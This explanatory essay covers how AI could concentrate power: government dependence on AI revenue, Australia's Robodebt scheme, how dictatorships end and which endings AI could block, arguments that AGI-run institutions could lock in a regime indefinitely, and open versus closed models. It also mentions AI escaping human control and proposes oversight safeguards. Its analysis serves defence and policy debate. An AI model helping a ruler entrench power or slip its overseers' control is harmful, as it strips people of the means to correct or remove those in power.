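Guyana, where ExxonMobil found vast offshore deposits in 2015, also shows how easily oil gets blamed for older problems. After an election in March 2020, its government refused for five months to accept defeat. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) attributes this to ethnic polarisation, winner-take-all elections and parties not firmly committed to democracy, all of which predate the discovery. But Guyana has received oil money for only a few years, so slower effects could still appear.

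Norway is a less reassuring precedent for AI than it seems, because its government has always needed its citizens' work. About 70% of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil. In 1995 Norway's fuel exports were worth 13% of its economy, compared with 46% in Kuwait. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but no democracy has yet had to survive after its government stopped depending on citizens' work for revenue.

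### What a general strike would threaten

An example shows how much leverage people could lose. Suppose two governments each collect 100 a month. The first gets 80 from taxing wages and spending, and 20 from other sources. The second gets 80 from four AI companies, and 20 from taxing wages and spending. If half the workers go on strike and taxes on wages and spending fall by half, the first government loses 40 a month and the second loses 10.

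The wage-funded government loses 40 a month, while the AI-funded government loses 10. If each has savings of 120 and refuses to cut its spending, the wage-funded government can hold out for three months and the AI-funded government for a year. Strikers who can last four months without pay would outlast the wage-funded government but not the AI-funded one.

A strike also stops trains, ports and hospitals, which may worry a government more than the lost revenue. That threat would weaken too if machines did those jobs.

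The AI-funded government would be much more vulnerable to the companies. Each company pays it 20 a month, so one company withholding its taxes would do twice as much damage as the general strike. The government could seize the company but would still need people or AI systems willing to run it.

A few workers would also keep a great deal of power. Striking oil workers helped bring down the Shah of Iran in 1979, although he did not depend on taxing most Iranians. Technicians who maintain data centres and power lines could cut off an AI-funded government's main income by striking, at least until robots could replace them.

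### Whether wages and votes could protect people

No large economy is close to funding its government from AI instead of its citizens' labour. Workers still receive about half of world output, and researchers disagree about whether AI has reduced the hiring of young people. Forecasts of when AI could do nearly all human work range from a few years to many decades.

Economists also have good reasons to think wages could hold up even if AI became better than people at most tasks. One is that computing power is limited. Suppose that in one hour a server can do either research worth $100 or bookkeeping that would take a person two hours. While servers are scarce enough to rent for $100 an hour, a company could pay a human bookkeeper up to $50 an hour. But if companies built so many servers that the rent fell to $1 an hour, they would pay a person no more than 50 cents an hour.

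Partial automation can even raise wages. If AI makes it cheap to design buildings but people still have to install the plumbing, more buildings go up and plumbers earn more, until robots can install the plumbing too. If many jobs that only people can do remain for decades, governments will still have plenty of wages to tax, and the intelligence curse may never happen. The argument that it will happen becomes much stronger if machines can do those jobs too.

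Voters could also protect themselves without bargaining power at work. Retired people produce little that a government can tax, but democracies spend heavily on their pensions, partly because they vote. A government that depended entirely on AI companies for revenue would still have to win elections, and a majority with no jobs would have a strong reason to vote for a share of the profits.

The evidence from oil suggests that elections could become less effective when politicians have enough money to please voters and still waste or steal much of it. Ross's review describes seven studies of regions and towns in countries with at least partly democratic elections. In all seven, oil money or similar windfalls helped local politicians stay in office longer. In Brazil, a 10% increase in federal transfers was also associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption found by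 random audits.

More seriously, a leader might ignore the result or cancel the election. If soldiers, officials and taxpayers could no longer stop the leader by refusing to cooperate, protecting the vote would depend on machines that followed the law and companies willing to withhold money.

### Barriers that provide income, and barriers that provide power

**A tax on AI companies or computing power** could replace lost wage taxes and pay for a basic income. *Position* proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and argues that legislatures should act before governments lose their incentive to help citizens. Such a tax would give people income but very little power, and it would make the government more dependent on the AI companies, which could threaten to move their data centres abroad. Drago and Laine worry that a country that spent the money on a basic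 income would fall behind those that spent it on more AI. Several countries could agree on a minimum rate, as many have done for corporate tax, but any of them could later withdraw.

**A public wealth fund** that buys shares in AI companies would make the public less dependent on yearly taxes. Whether citizens gain any power depends on who controls the fund. Ross notes that such savings may help autocrats keep their supporters when revenue falls, so a fund could entrench a bad government as easily as it could benefit the public.

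Even a democratic government can reduce what citizens receive from a public fund. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 its governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee the payments.

Broad share ownership would give people a claim on the profits that a government could not cut in an ordinary budget. But it would give them power only if their shares carried enough votes. At Anthropic, for example, the public could own all the ordinary stock and the founders could still outvote it. People could also lose their votes by selling their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many soon sold them cheaply. A legislature could prevent this by giving people voting shares that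 nobody may sell, but it would have to buy those shares from the companies' present owners or force the companies to issue more.

A government could also pay AI revenue directly to citizens and then tax some of it back. The money would be the same, but officials would have to collect it from citizens. Ross's review describes an experiment in which 1,863 villagers in Indonesia monitored officials more closely when the experiment involved taxation, but not when it involved a windfall. The evidence from national politics is weaker. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist quoted by Ross, found that heavy taxes in the region had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy. Taxing the money back would also give citizens no leverage if the government could stop paying it out.

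**Constitutional guarantees** can protect people's income or their power, and each needs a different rule. A right to a minimum income would help people survive, but the government would still decide everything else. Requiring an elected parliament's consent to spend AI revenue would give voters' representatives control over the government's main source of money. Legislators would need to adopt this rule while workers could still strike and the government still needed their taxes, because a government with its own income would have little reason to agree.

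A leader may also suspend a constitution, as Kuwait's emir did with several articles when he dissolved the National Assembly. Such a rule would be harder to evade if the money went into accounts controlled by several independent institutions, which could release it only after a parliamentary vote. A leader who closed parliament would then lose access to most of the government's income, as long as the people running the accounts refused to hand it over.

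## Australia's Robodebt: automated harm that nobody set out to cause

Robodebt was the nickname of an Australian government scheme that automatically claimed money back from welfare recipients. Between 2015 and 2019 it produced 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). The government depended on its people's taxes and faced regular elections when it set up the scheme. An agency replaced staff with a computer program to save money, and welfare recipients lost a protection they hadn't known the staff gave them. Nobody used the scheme to seize power, but the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that AI could cause similar losses throughout society.

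### How averaging created debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight and receive less when they earn more. Employers report each worker's pay to the tax office as a total for the year. The Department of Human Services had long compared the two sets of records, and its officers investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. They contacted the recipient, examined the file and could demand information from employers.

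In 2015 the government approved a plan to process 866,857 past mismatches with as few staff as possible. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, described the method in its 2023 report, which Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes at length. The government asked recipients to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the program divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights it covered. The government treated this average as the recipient's real income and demanded repayment of any benefit above what that income allowed.

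Suppose that a student works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each, then stops working and claims a benefit for the other 13. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $150 (these rules are invented, but the real ones worked in a similar way). She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing, receives the full $500 and owes nothing. But her employer has reported $26,000 for the whole year, so the program assumes that she earned

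$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000

in every fortnight. That income would have reduced her benefit by half of $850, or $425, so the program concludes that she owes

13 × $425 = $5,525.

The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing her debt to $6,077.50.

The program would have been right about somebody who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming benefits. Both people have the same annual income, so the annual figure can't show which of them cheated. Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the royal commission, explained on the blog Austaxpolicy that the method worked especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

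Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof. Officers had previously looked for evidence that a debt existed, but recipients had to prove that it didn't, sometimes with records from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep. Some were too ill or distressed to respond. The department could deduct the alleged debt from their current benefits or take their tax refunds. The royal commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department accused them of owing money.

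IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who points out that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". Anyone with a calculator could check its central step. A modern AI model might have read the student's payslips and cancelled the debt, but it might also have made mistakes that were much harder to trace. Robodebt resembles later AI systems mainly in its scale and in how little it relied on human judgement. By late 2016 it could send about 20,000 notices a week, which matched the number of cases officers had investigated in a year.

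### Why the scheme lasted four years

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging might be unlawful. The proposal ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed". A pilot then indicated that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably wrong. Managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so they reported a success.

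In January 2017 a staff member told a journalist about the false debts. The responsible minister dictated a response less than 15 minutes after hearing of this, but it did not address the false debts. According to a summary of the whistleblower's complaints, officers were not allowed to check the program's results against evidence that recipients had already supplied.

The department paused the program that month, but resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded in April that it was lawful. Officials had misled the Ombudsman about the earlier legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had done so intentionally, and that another had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while preparing the original proposal. It cleared the other four people it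 investigated. Nobody seems to have wanted false debts, but the scheme continued partly because officials deliberately hid its flaws.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that tribunals also ruled against averaging many times. The department still used it for everybody else until a court case ended the practice. Victoria Legal Aid announced a challenge in February 2019, and in September the Solicitor-General advised the government that parts of the averaging process broke the law. In November the government agreed to court orders declaring that it could not base a debt on averaging alone.

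By then Robodebt had cost A$606 million and recovered A$785 million, of which the government later had to repay A$746 million. Carney puts the total in repayments, cancelled debts and compensation at A$2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025. In September 2026 the government was still preparing a law to make compensation tax-free for about 125,000 people, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

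### From one agency to a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, begins with the reasons the economy, the state and culture broadly serve people. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems cannot work without people. Companies need customers with wages to spend, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Governments need taxpayers and officials. Ideas need people to adopt them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers would usually disappear with them.

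Robodebt supports the claim that replacing officials with automation can remove a protection for the public. The department employed officers to recover money, but because they examined each case, they also protected recipients from false debts. Recipients lost that protection when the program replaced the officers' checks, even though they kept their votes and legal rights. The case can't show what happens when a government no longer needs its workers' taxes, because Australia's government needed them throughout.

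In the next step, competition pushes companies and states to automate because their rivals have. As more work goes to AI, employers and workers have less reason to invest in human skills, which makes people even easier to replace. Robodebt fits this step poorly because the department had no competitor and the pressure came from ministers who wanted savings. Most of the savings also turned out to be imaginary, and a company that made such a mistake might have gone bankrupt.

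*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI will pursue an institution's existing goals more effectively, including the harmful ones, and Robodebt is a good example. Managers wanted many reviews and large savings, and the program provided both by charging people who owed nothing.

Losses in one area could weaken resistance in others. Government support for the unemployed could solve an economic problem but create a political one, because they would come to depend on a state that depends less on them. Culture could also change if people relied on AI for news, advice and companionship. AI systems can already pass ideas to one another. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody persona called Sydney. Stories about it entered the training data of later models, including some from other companies, which would then imitate Sydney when given a few lines of prompting.

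Australia's experience is mostly evidence against this last step. Journalists could still publish the complaints, lawyers could go to court, judges could rule against the government, and a later government could open an inquiry into its predecessor. For people to lose influence permanently, all of these checks would have to weaken at about the same time.

### Whether people could resist or reverse it

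People could use AI to defend themselves. The student could give her payslips to an assistant that would find the error in seconds, write her appeal and perhaps put her in touch with thousands of others in the same position. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing such AI delegates but argues that obedient AI would not be enough, because every system could do what its user wanted while institutions stopped serving people. The department would have an obedient AI too. An assistant can also use only the rights its user has, and if the law lets the department collect a disputed debt immediately, the student loses her money before anyone reads her appeal.

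Voters did not stop Robodebt, though elections could be another way to undo harmful automation. The governing coalition won in 2016 and 2019, and the number of victims equalled only about 3% of the electorate. The Labor Party promised a royal commission and won in 2022, after averaging had ended. Politicians would probably react faster to automation that harmed most voters rather than a poor minority.

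*Gradual Disempowerment* replies that most people may not feel harmed until late. In its simplified model of automation, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Voters would therefore have the most power to act while they were still getting richer. This result depends on the assumption that AI takes over all remaining tasks within a fixed time.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts also assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt this process by provoking strikes and bans, or by leaving companies with too few customers. But a country that held back alone might fall behind others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the scenario into a flowchart that leads from capable AI to widespread use, lost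 jobs and people who cannot afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to come late in this chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. The flowchart helps locate possible barriers, but it is not evidence that each step will lead to the next.

Recent events in Australia suggest that governments learn from such disasters, though not reliably. *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations* (Tse, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the treasurer confirmed a pause in tax-office letters about overdue pension contributions, after reports had compared them with Robodebt. But a month earlier, according to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026), the government had confirmed that it would resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties, which it had begun suspending more than two years before because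 of computer errors and failures to follow its own policy.

A ministry that automated its work for innocent reasons would also be more useful to a later leader with worse motives. This matters even if, as one could object, a process that leaves no human in charge is not itself extreme power concentration. A prime minister who wanted to cut off benefits in districts that voted for the opposition would once have needed thousands of officials to cooperate, but in an automated ministry might need only a few engineers to change a rule. Protecting recipients from careless automation could therefore also protect them from deliberate abuse.

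### Rights that could stop another Robodebt

Legal review before launch would have been the easiest way to prevent the harm, but the ministers who approved Robodebt did not see the result of the review it received. The royal commission recommended that every new policy proposal include a statement on whether it needs a change in the law, any legal advice on that question, and a statement on whether the government's own law firm agrees. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process. Legal review can't stop an unfair scheme that parliament has made lawful, but a government would at least have to defend its method in public to get the law passed.

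Making a named official answerable for each decision would restore some of the judgement that officers used to exercise, provided the official has time to use it. With 20,000 notices a week, one person working 40 hours would have about seven seconds for each. If a proper check took an hour, the department would need 500 people. Parliament would have to limit how many cases one official may approve, and ministers seeking savings would press to raise that limit. Punishing officials afterwards is a weaker safeguard. The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings more than six years after averaging ended, and it did not refer either official for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible.

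A right to reasons would have required the department to tell the student in its letter that it assumed she earned $1,000 in each fortnight, and she would have seen the mistake at once. The royal commission recommended explaining automated decisions in plain language and letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the agency not collect a debt while somebody is disputing it, unless a law expressly says otherwise. The agency, not the recipient, would then lose money from delay, so it would have a reason to check its claims before sending them. Some people who owed money would appeal just to gain time, but the agency could still collect from them later.

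Individual appeals do little to fix a faulty method. If 5% of Robodebt's 526,000 victims had appealed and all had won, almost 500,000 would still have had false debts. The royal commission recommended publishing important tribunal rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention. A stronger rule would require an agency to suspend the method or take the case to a higher court when it loses on a point affecting many people. Carney concludes that Australia has restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but has neglected measures against harm to whole groups.

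Robodebt's officers could often have corrected false debts if their instructions had let them. The royal commission recommended consulting frontline staff and responding to their feedback, but this doesn't let them override a program. Parliament could let any officer suspend a debt and require the whole program to stop if officers overturned more than, say, 5% of a random sample of debts. Robodebt's pilot would have failed that test by a wide margin. Managers could still discourage overrides by setting staff targets for money recovered, so an outside auditor would need to see the results. The commission also recommended a body to audit automated decisions, but an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) said in April that nothing had changed.

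### When the appeal is automated too

Automated appeals might help people who would never appeal themselves, because an AI system could check every debt without waiting for a complaint. Many Robodebt recipients did not respond to the first letter, let alone go to a tribunal. But the second system would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. If it also divided the student's income by 26, it would confirm her $5,525 debt every time.

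The power to change a decision matters as much as accuracy. The New Daily describes Australian programs in which a reviewer, or even the tribunal, can only order another assessment. The system then decides again, so someone could win every appeal and still get the same answer. The issue keeps coming before parliament, which passed a disability support bill in August 2026 amid a dispute over automation, according to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026).

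A safer rule would let a machine grant an appeal but not reject one. The student could submit her payslips and have the debt cancelled within minutes. If the machine did not grant her appeal, an official with the authority to cancel the debt would have to decide, and the agency could not collect in the meantime. If 500,000 people appealed in a year and the machine granted 80% of the appeals, officials would have to decide the other 100,000. At an hour each, that would take about 60 full-time staff. Dishonest applicants would look for ways to fool the machine, so officials would also need to check some of the appeals it granted.

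The officials would have to be able to judge a case without the machine's help. If they see only its summary, they will usually agree with it, and after ten years the agency may employ nobody who has assessed a claim from the original documents. To prevent this, parliament could require officials to decide one case in a hundred without seeing the machine's answer, and to publish how often their decisions differed from the machine's. Staff would keep their skills, and a high error rate in a program like Robodebt would show up within weeks. A minister would have to ask parliament to change the law to abolish the requirement.

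## How dictatorships have ended, and which endings AI could prevent

Between 1946 and 2008, regime insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally. Popular uprisings removed far fewer. A ruler who wanted to use AI to make a regime permanent would have to guard against both, as well as election defeats, foreign invasion and their own death.

### How leaders and regimes have fallen

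In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office unconstitutionally in those years, and could establish how 303 of them fell. The count excludes leaders who died naturally or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession.

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz counted regimes instead of leaders. They define a regime as the basic rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders can come from and whose interests shape policy. They found 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. According to *all_gwf_periods*, a published summary of their data, 57 were still in power at the end of 2010, so 223 had ended.

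| Ending | Leaders, 1946–2008 | Regimes, 1946–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders (for regimes, military coups only) | 205 | 77 |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 38 |
| Pressure to democratise (for regimes, an opponent's election victory) | 30 | 59 |
| Assassination | 20 | – |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Included in "other" |
| Victory by rebels or in a civil war | – | 17 |
| Other | – | 32 |
| Total | 303 | 223 |

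In QoG's *Regime Failure*, the "other" category covers foreign invasions, insiders changing the regime's rules, and states collapsing or ceasing to exist.

Insiders removed many more leaders than regimes because a coup often replaces one member of the ruling group with another. When Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the regime continued. Protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia in 2011, ending both regimes. A new dictatorship replaced the Shah's, while Tunisia became a democracy. Geddes and colleagues find that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and that fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

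The number of regimes depends heavily on what counts as a change of rules. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) counts 925 regimes, including democracies, while Geddes and colleagues count 487. For example, the 2018 paper divides the Iranian monarchy of 1925 to 1979 into three regimes, separated by an invasion in 1941 and a coup in 1953. Any estimate of how long dictatorships last is therefore rough.

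### Replacing the inner circle

Svolik argues that coups are common because no court can enforce a dictator's agreement to share power. Few dictators control enough soldiers and money to rule alone, so they share power with allies, who can hold them to the agreement only by threatening a coup. If the dictator takes a little more power than agreed, the allies may let it pass because they aren't sure a coup would succeed. After several such steps, they may be too weak to stop the next one. Svolik calls a ruler who has reached this point an "established" autocrat, and gives Stalin as an example.

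Colleagues rarely overthrow an established autocrat. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied how long-serving authoritarian leaders, other than monarchs, have left office since the Cold War. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, 31% died in office, 24% fell to revolts and only 10% to coups. AI would therefore help a ruler most in the early years, when allies can still mount a successful coup.

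To prevent coups, AI would have to watch a dictator's allies or do their work. Current language models can do some of the watching, but plotters can still meet in person, and false alarms might frighten loyal generals into plotting. Machines that could replace the generals, the secret police and the troops are still speculative.

Even then, the engineers who could retrain those machines would become the ruler's new inner circle. The ruler would have fewer people to watch and reward, but a coup would also need fewer plotters. Five engineers who could change whom the whole army obeys would be more dangerous than five generals who each command only part of it.

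### Preventing revolt and negotiation

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city. The crowd of about 100,000 turned against him, protests spread across the country, and the army stopped using force against protesters. He was under arrest within three days. To save a ruler like him, AI would have to find the organisers early, deter others from joining, and supply forces that would keep shooting if deterrence failed.

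Current systems can partly do the first two, though China's surveillance seems to suppress local unrest better than national protests. The third would require an automated force that no country is publicly known to have. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, reports that revolt has become a more common way for autocrats to fall since the Cold War, and coups less common.

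Rulers usually negotiate reform only when they decide that holding on has become more dangerous than leaving. AI could prevent such reform just by making them feel safe. This would be a serious loss, because nearly three-quarters of the regimes that ended without coercion, through elections or rule changes by insiders, became democracies, compared with fewer than one in five of those that ended through coups, uprisings, rebellions or invasions. Geddes and colleagues did not control for differences between the countries, which may explain some of that gap. But if AI closed off peaceful exits first, the remaining endings would probably be those most likely to produce another dictatorship.

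Dictators who rule personally, without a strong party or officer corps to restrain them, already have good reason not to negotiate, since 69% of them are exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing power. A ruler with an automated state would probably rule this way, because AI would reduce the need for a party or an officer corps. Other countries could make leaving more attractive by offering safe exile, as Geddes and colleagues suggest, but the offer would do little to persuade a ruler who felt completely secure.

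### Foreign enemies and the ruler's death

Foreign intervention accounts for only 16 of Svolik's 303 cases, but it is the only ending that needs no cooperation from anyone inside the country. To prevent it, AI would have to win the war or deter the attack, as nuclear weapons already do for North Korea. Current models can help, for example by finding flaws in an enemy's software, but rivals can use similar models. Lasting safety from every foreign army would require a much larger lead in AI than anyone has today.

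Long-serving rulers most often leave power by dying, but their deaths rarely end their regimes. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. They report in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* that the regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when rulers left office in other ways. After five years, the figures were 76% and 32%.

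When President Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the prime minister took over smoothly, although the constitution gave the job to the chairman of the Senate. The people around a dying ruler have usually supported the regime until then, and they could lose their privileges if they fight over the succession. When the leader died, 22% of regimes without a strong party or military collapsed, compared with 6% of the others.

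A regime can therefore outlast its ruler without help from AI, but a successor may abandon the ruler's aims. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him as Spain's head of state, and Spain held free elections within two years of Franco's death in 1975. Naming an heir early is also dangerous, because the heir can build a following. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 but remained head of the Security Council. In January 2022, the successor forced him out of that post.

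An AI executor might solve both problems. It could stay switched off until the ruler died, so it could not gather supporters beforehand, and it would have no ambitions of its own if its training had worked. Current models can imitate a leader's writing and apply written principles to new questions. Nobody has shown that a model would apply a ruler's principles faithfully for decades, in situations the ruler never imagined, while powerful people tried to tamper with it.

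### The argument for indefinite rule

Preventing some of these endings would lengthen a dictatorship without making it permanent. The median autocratic regime in Geddes and colleagues' data lasted 14 years. Suppose, as a simplification, that each kind of ending has a constant chance of happening each year, independently of the others. Without coups, 146 of the 223 endings would remain, and the median would rise to

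14 ÷ (146/223) ≈ 21 years.

Without coups, uprisings or rebel victories, the median dictatorship would last about 34 years. To raise the median to 1,000 years, AI would have to remove 98.6% of the total risk that a dictatorship ends.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could make even longer rule possible. They think institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any fixed set of aims for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely.

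People forget, age and die, and each generation understands its founders a little differently. Computers can copy information exactly and correct damage. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of every bit (a 0 or a 1), and each copy independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong when the computer checks them. If the computer goes with the majority, it will choose the wrong value only about three times in a million. More copies and more frequent checks can make errors as rare as the regime wants.

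People can disagree about what a text means even when they have exact copies of it, as arguments over old constitutions show. A regime could therefore store a whole AI system that understood the founder's aims, and consult it whenever a new question came up. Restarting the system from the stored original would stop its interpretation of those aims from gradually changing.

The last step is enforcement. Copies of the system could staff the army, the police and the courts. They would all have the same aims and wouldn't grow old or need successors, so the regime would no longer face the threats from insiders and crowds that ended many earlier ones. If no outside power could defeat it, only something like a natural disaster too large to survive could end it.

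This is a strong argument that ageing, forgetting and succession need not limit a future regime, but it depends on major assumptions, including that the AI reliably has the intended aims and that the regime has no serious rivals.

### What could still bring such a regime down

Exact copying also preserves mistakes. If training gave the AI a slightly wrong idea of the ruler's aims, every copy would share it, and a copy asked to check the others would approve of their behavior. A system that never changed might also fall behind in science and war, but letting it keep learning could make it drift from its original aims. The regime could have the original system check its more advanced successors, but the original might not understand them.

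Copies of an AI with identical aims could still become rivals. The copy running the army and the one running the police would see different evidence, and each might conclude that someone had hacked the other. Dictators and their allies have no independent authority to settle their disputes, and the copies might not have one either. Designers could appoint a panel of unmodified copies as judges, but this would work only if the army's copy accepted the panel's ruling.

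The regime would also depend on the people who maintained its machines and the foreign companies that supplied its chips. Until robots could replace them all, any of them could demand something in return.

Economic failure has helped bring down many governments. Djuve and colleagues find that low income and slow growth predict regime breakdown, and that low income is strongly associated with popular uprisings. Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of a book on how dictatorships work, also notes that economic crises often hasten their fall. Poverty threatens a ruler partly because hungry people protest and unpaid soldiers desert. But it would be less of a threat to a ruler whose soldiers were machines, as long as the regime could still afford electricity and spare parts.

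Rulers may also change their minds. A ruler who permanently fixed a regime's aims at 40 could not correct them at 60, so many rulers would want to keep a way to revise them. Anyone who deceived, blackmailed or impersonated the ruler could then change the aims too. A ruler could prevent this by giving up the power to make changes, but would then have to live with any mistake in the original design.

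The objections about rivals and maintenance seem the most convincing, because they hold even if the ruler makes no mistakes. They are also the ones that a large enough capability lead could remove. Even if the objections are all right, an AI-supported dictatorship could still last 50 or 100 years.

### Keeping rule reversible

Having more than one independent great power is the best protection against permanent rule over the whole world. A second power can shelter exiles, withhold supplies and keep developing AI that the first does not control. This protection still exists, since China's best models are probably less than a year behind America's. A leader could remove it only by conquering the other powers, outgrowing them or persuading them to merge, and they would have strong reasons to resist. It does much less to protect people inside a single dictatorship, because foreign powers rarely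 overthrow dictators and have often supported them.

Term limits work at an earlier stage. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite Kristin McKie's finding that about a third of leaders who reached the end of their final term between 1975 and 2018 tried to evade the limit, and that about half of those failed. So roughly one in six of all these leaders succeeded. Limits probably survive best where leaders are already weak, so these figures may overstate how well they work. But a fixed date also helps opponents coordinate, because they know when to act. Leaders who get past the limit are much harder to remove. Of 13 authoritarian leaders who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009, 12 stayed at least another decade or died in office.

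A legislature could build term limits into military AI by requiring a president's command codes to expire on the last day of the term. A court or an electoral commission would then issue new codes to the lawful successor. The army would object to weapons that stopped working in wartime, so the expiry might apply only to domestic use. A president could order engineers to remove the expiry, but they would then know they were helping with a power grab.

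Emergency powers over AI, such as permission to search everyone's messages after an attack, should expire much sooner unless lawmakers renew them, so that blocking a vote ends the powers instead of prolonging them. In Seoul, martial law would have continued if soldiers had kept lawmakers out of the chamber. If it had needed the Assembly's approval to last beyond a few hours, keeping them out would have caused it to expire.

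Renewing such powers can become routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs 60% of the members. The same rule could apply to emergency uses of AI. When the powers lapsed, the system would have to close the officials' accounts and delete the data they had collected, or much of the power would remain.

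Overseers should be able to withdraw any AI's authority, in practice as well as in law. A court may have the right to suspend the system that runs a country's pensions, but it will hesitate to do so if the pensions can't be paid any other way. Legislatures could require each ministry to run its essential services without its main AI system for one week a year, using trained staff or another supplier's model. These tests would be expensive, and a leader who wanted the system to become irreplaceable could quietly cut their funding, so an auditor who reports to the legislature would have to confirm that each test took place. The overseers must also include people the ruler cannot dismiss, because if only the ruler can switch off the system, nobody else has a way to reverse the ruler's decisions.

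## Barriers that reduce one danger and increase another

A measure that stops one group from seizing power with AI can strengthen another group, or make a different disaster more likely. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes several ways the arrival of AGI could go very badly. Terrorists could use AI to cause a catastrophe, AI could escape human control, a few people could take over a democracy, or authoritarian countries could overtake democratic ones. Barak thinks the most likely cause of a bad outcome is a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine.

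Measures against terrorists misusing AI often conflict with measures against concentrated power. Keeping the best models, and the research behind them, in a few trusted hands makes it harder for a terrorist to misuse them. But it is harder for a few people to dominate everyone else when many people can use the models and see how governments and companies use them.

Barak's "hot mess" scenario shows how control can backfire. People blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most lucrative customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and keeps all new models from the public. The best models are then used only for AI research and national security. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret project. Eventually one side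 believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

Nobody can assign a probability to a scenario with this many steps, but the government's part in it is plausible. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers, though the government lifted the controls after 18 days. Barak favours wide distribution, with narrow restrictions against measurable risks. Barak works at OpenAI, which earns money from wide distribution, although the essay gives Barak's personal views.

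### Strong models for many people or for a few

Many poorly funded institutions, including some hospitals, can't afford a full-time security team, which makes them easier targets for hackers. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because an AI agent could install updates and monitor a hospital's network day and night. But the hospital would need access to a good model. In the short run, attackers may adopt new models faster than defenders, which is an argument for giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

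The case for control is stronger in biology. Many people may already be able to get the materials and equipment for a biological weapon, so lack of knowledge is a larger part of the obstacle. Defenders are also slower, because a government can't vaccinate a population overnight the way a software company can send a fix to every customer. Barak is less sure that defenders have the advantage here, and thinks models' refusals can give them time to develop better virus detection, faster vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. That time runs out when somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model, and open-weight models have recently been three to ten months behind closed ones.

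The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* accepts that open-weight models prevent power concentration, but argues that they require strong defences against misuse. AI companies have a commercial interest in this question. Masnick (2026) reports that Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models in July 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first, but OpenAI and Google did within days. Limits would protect the public from some misuse and these three companies from free competitors, so outsiders can't easily tell which matters more to the companies.

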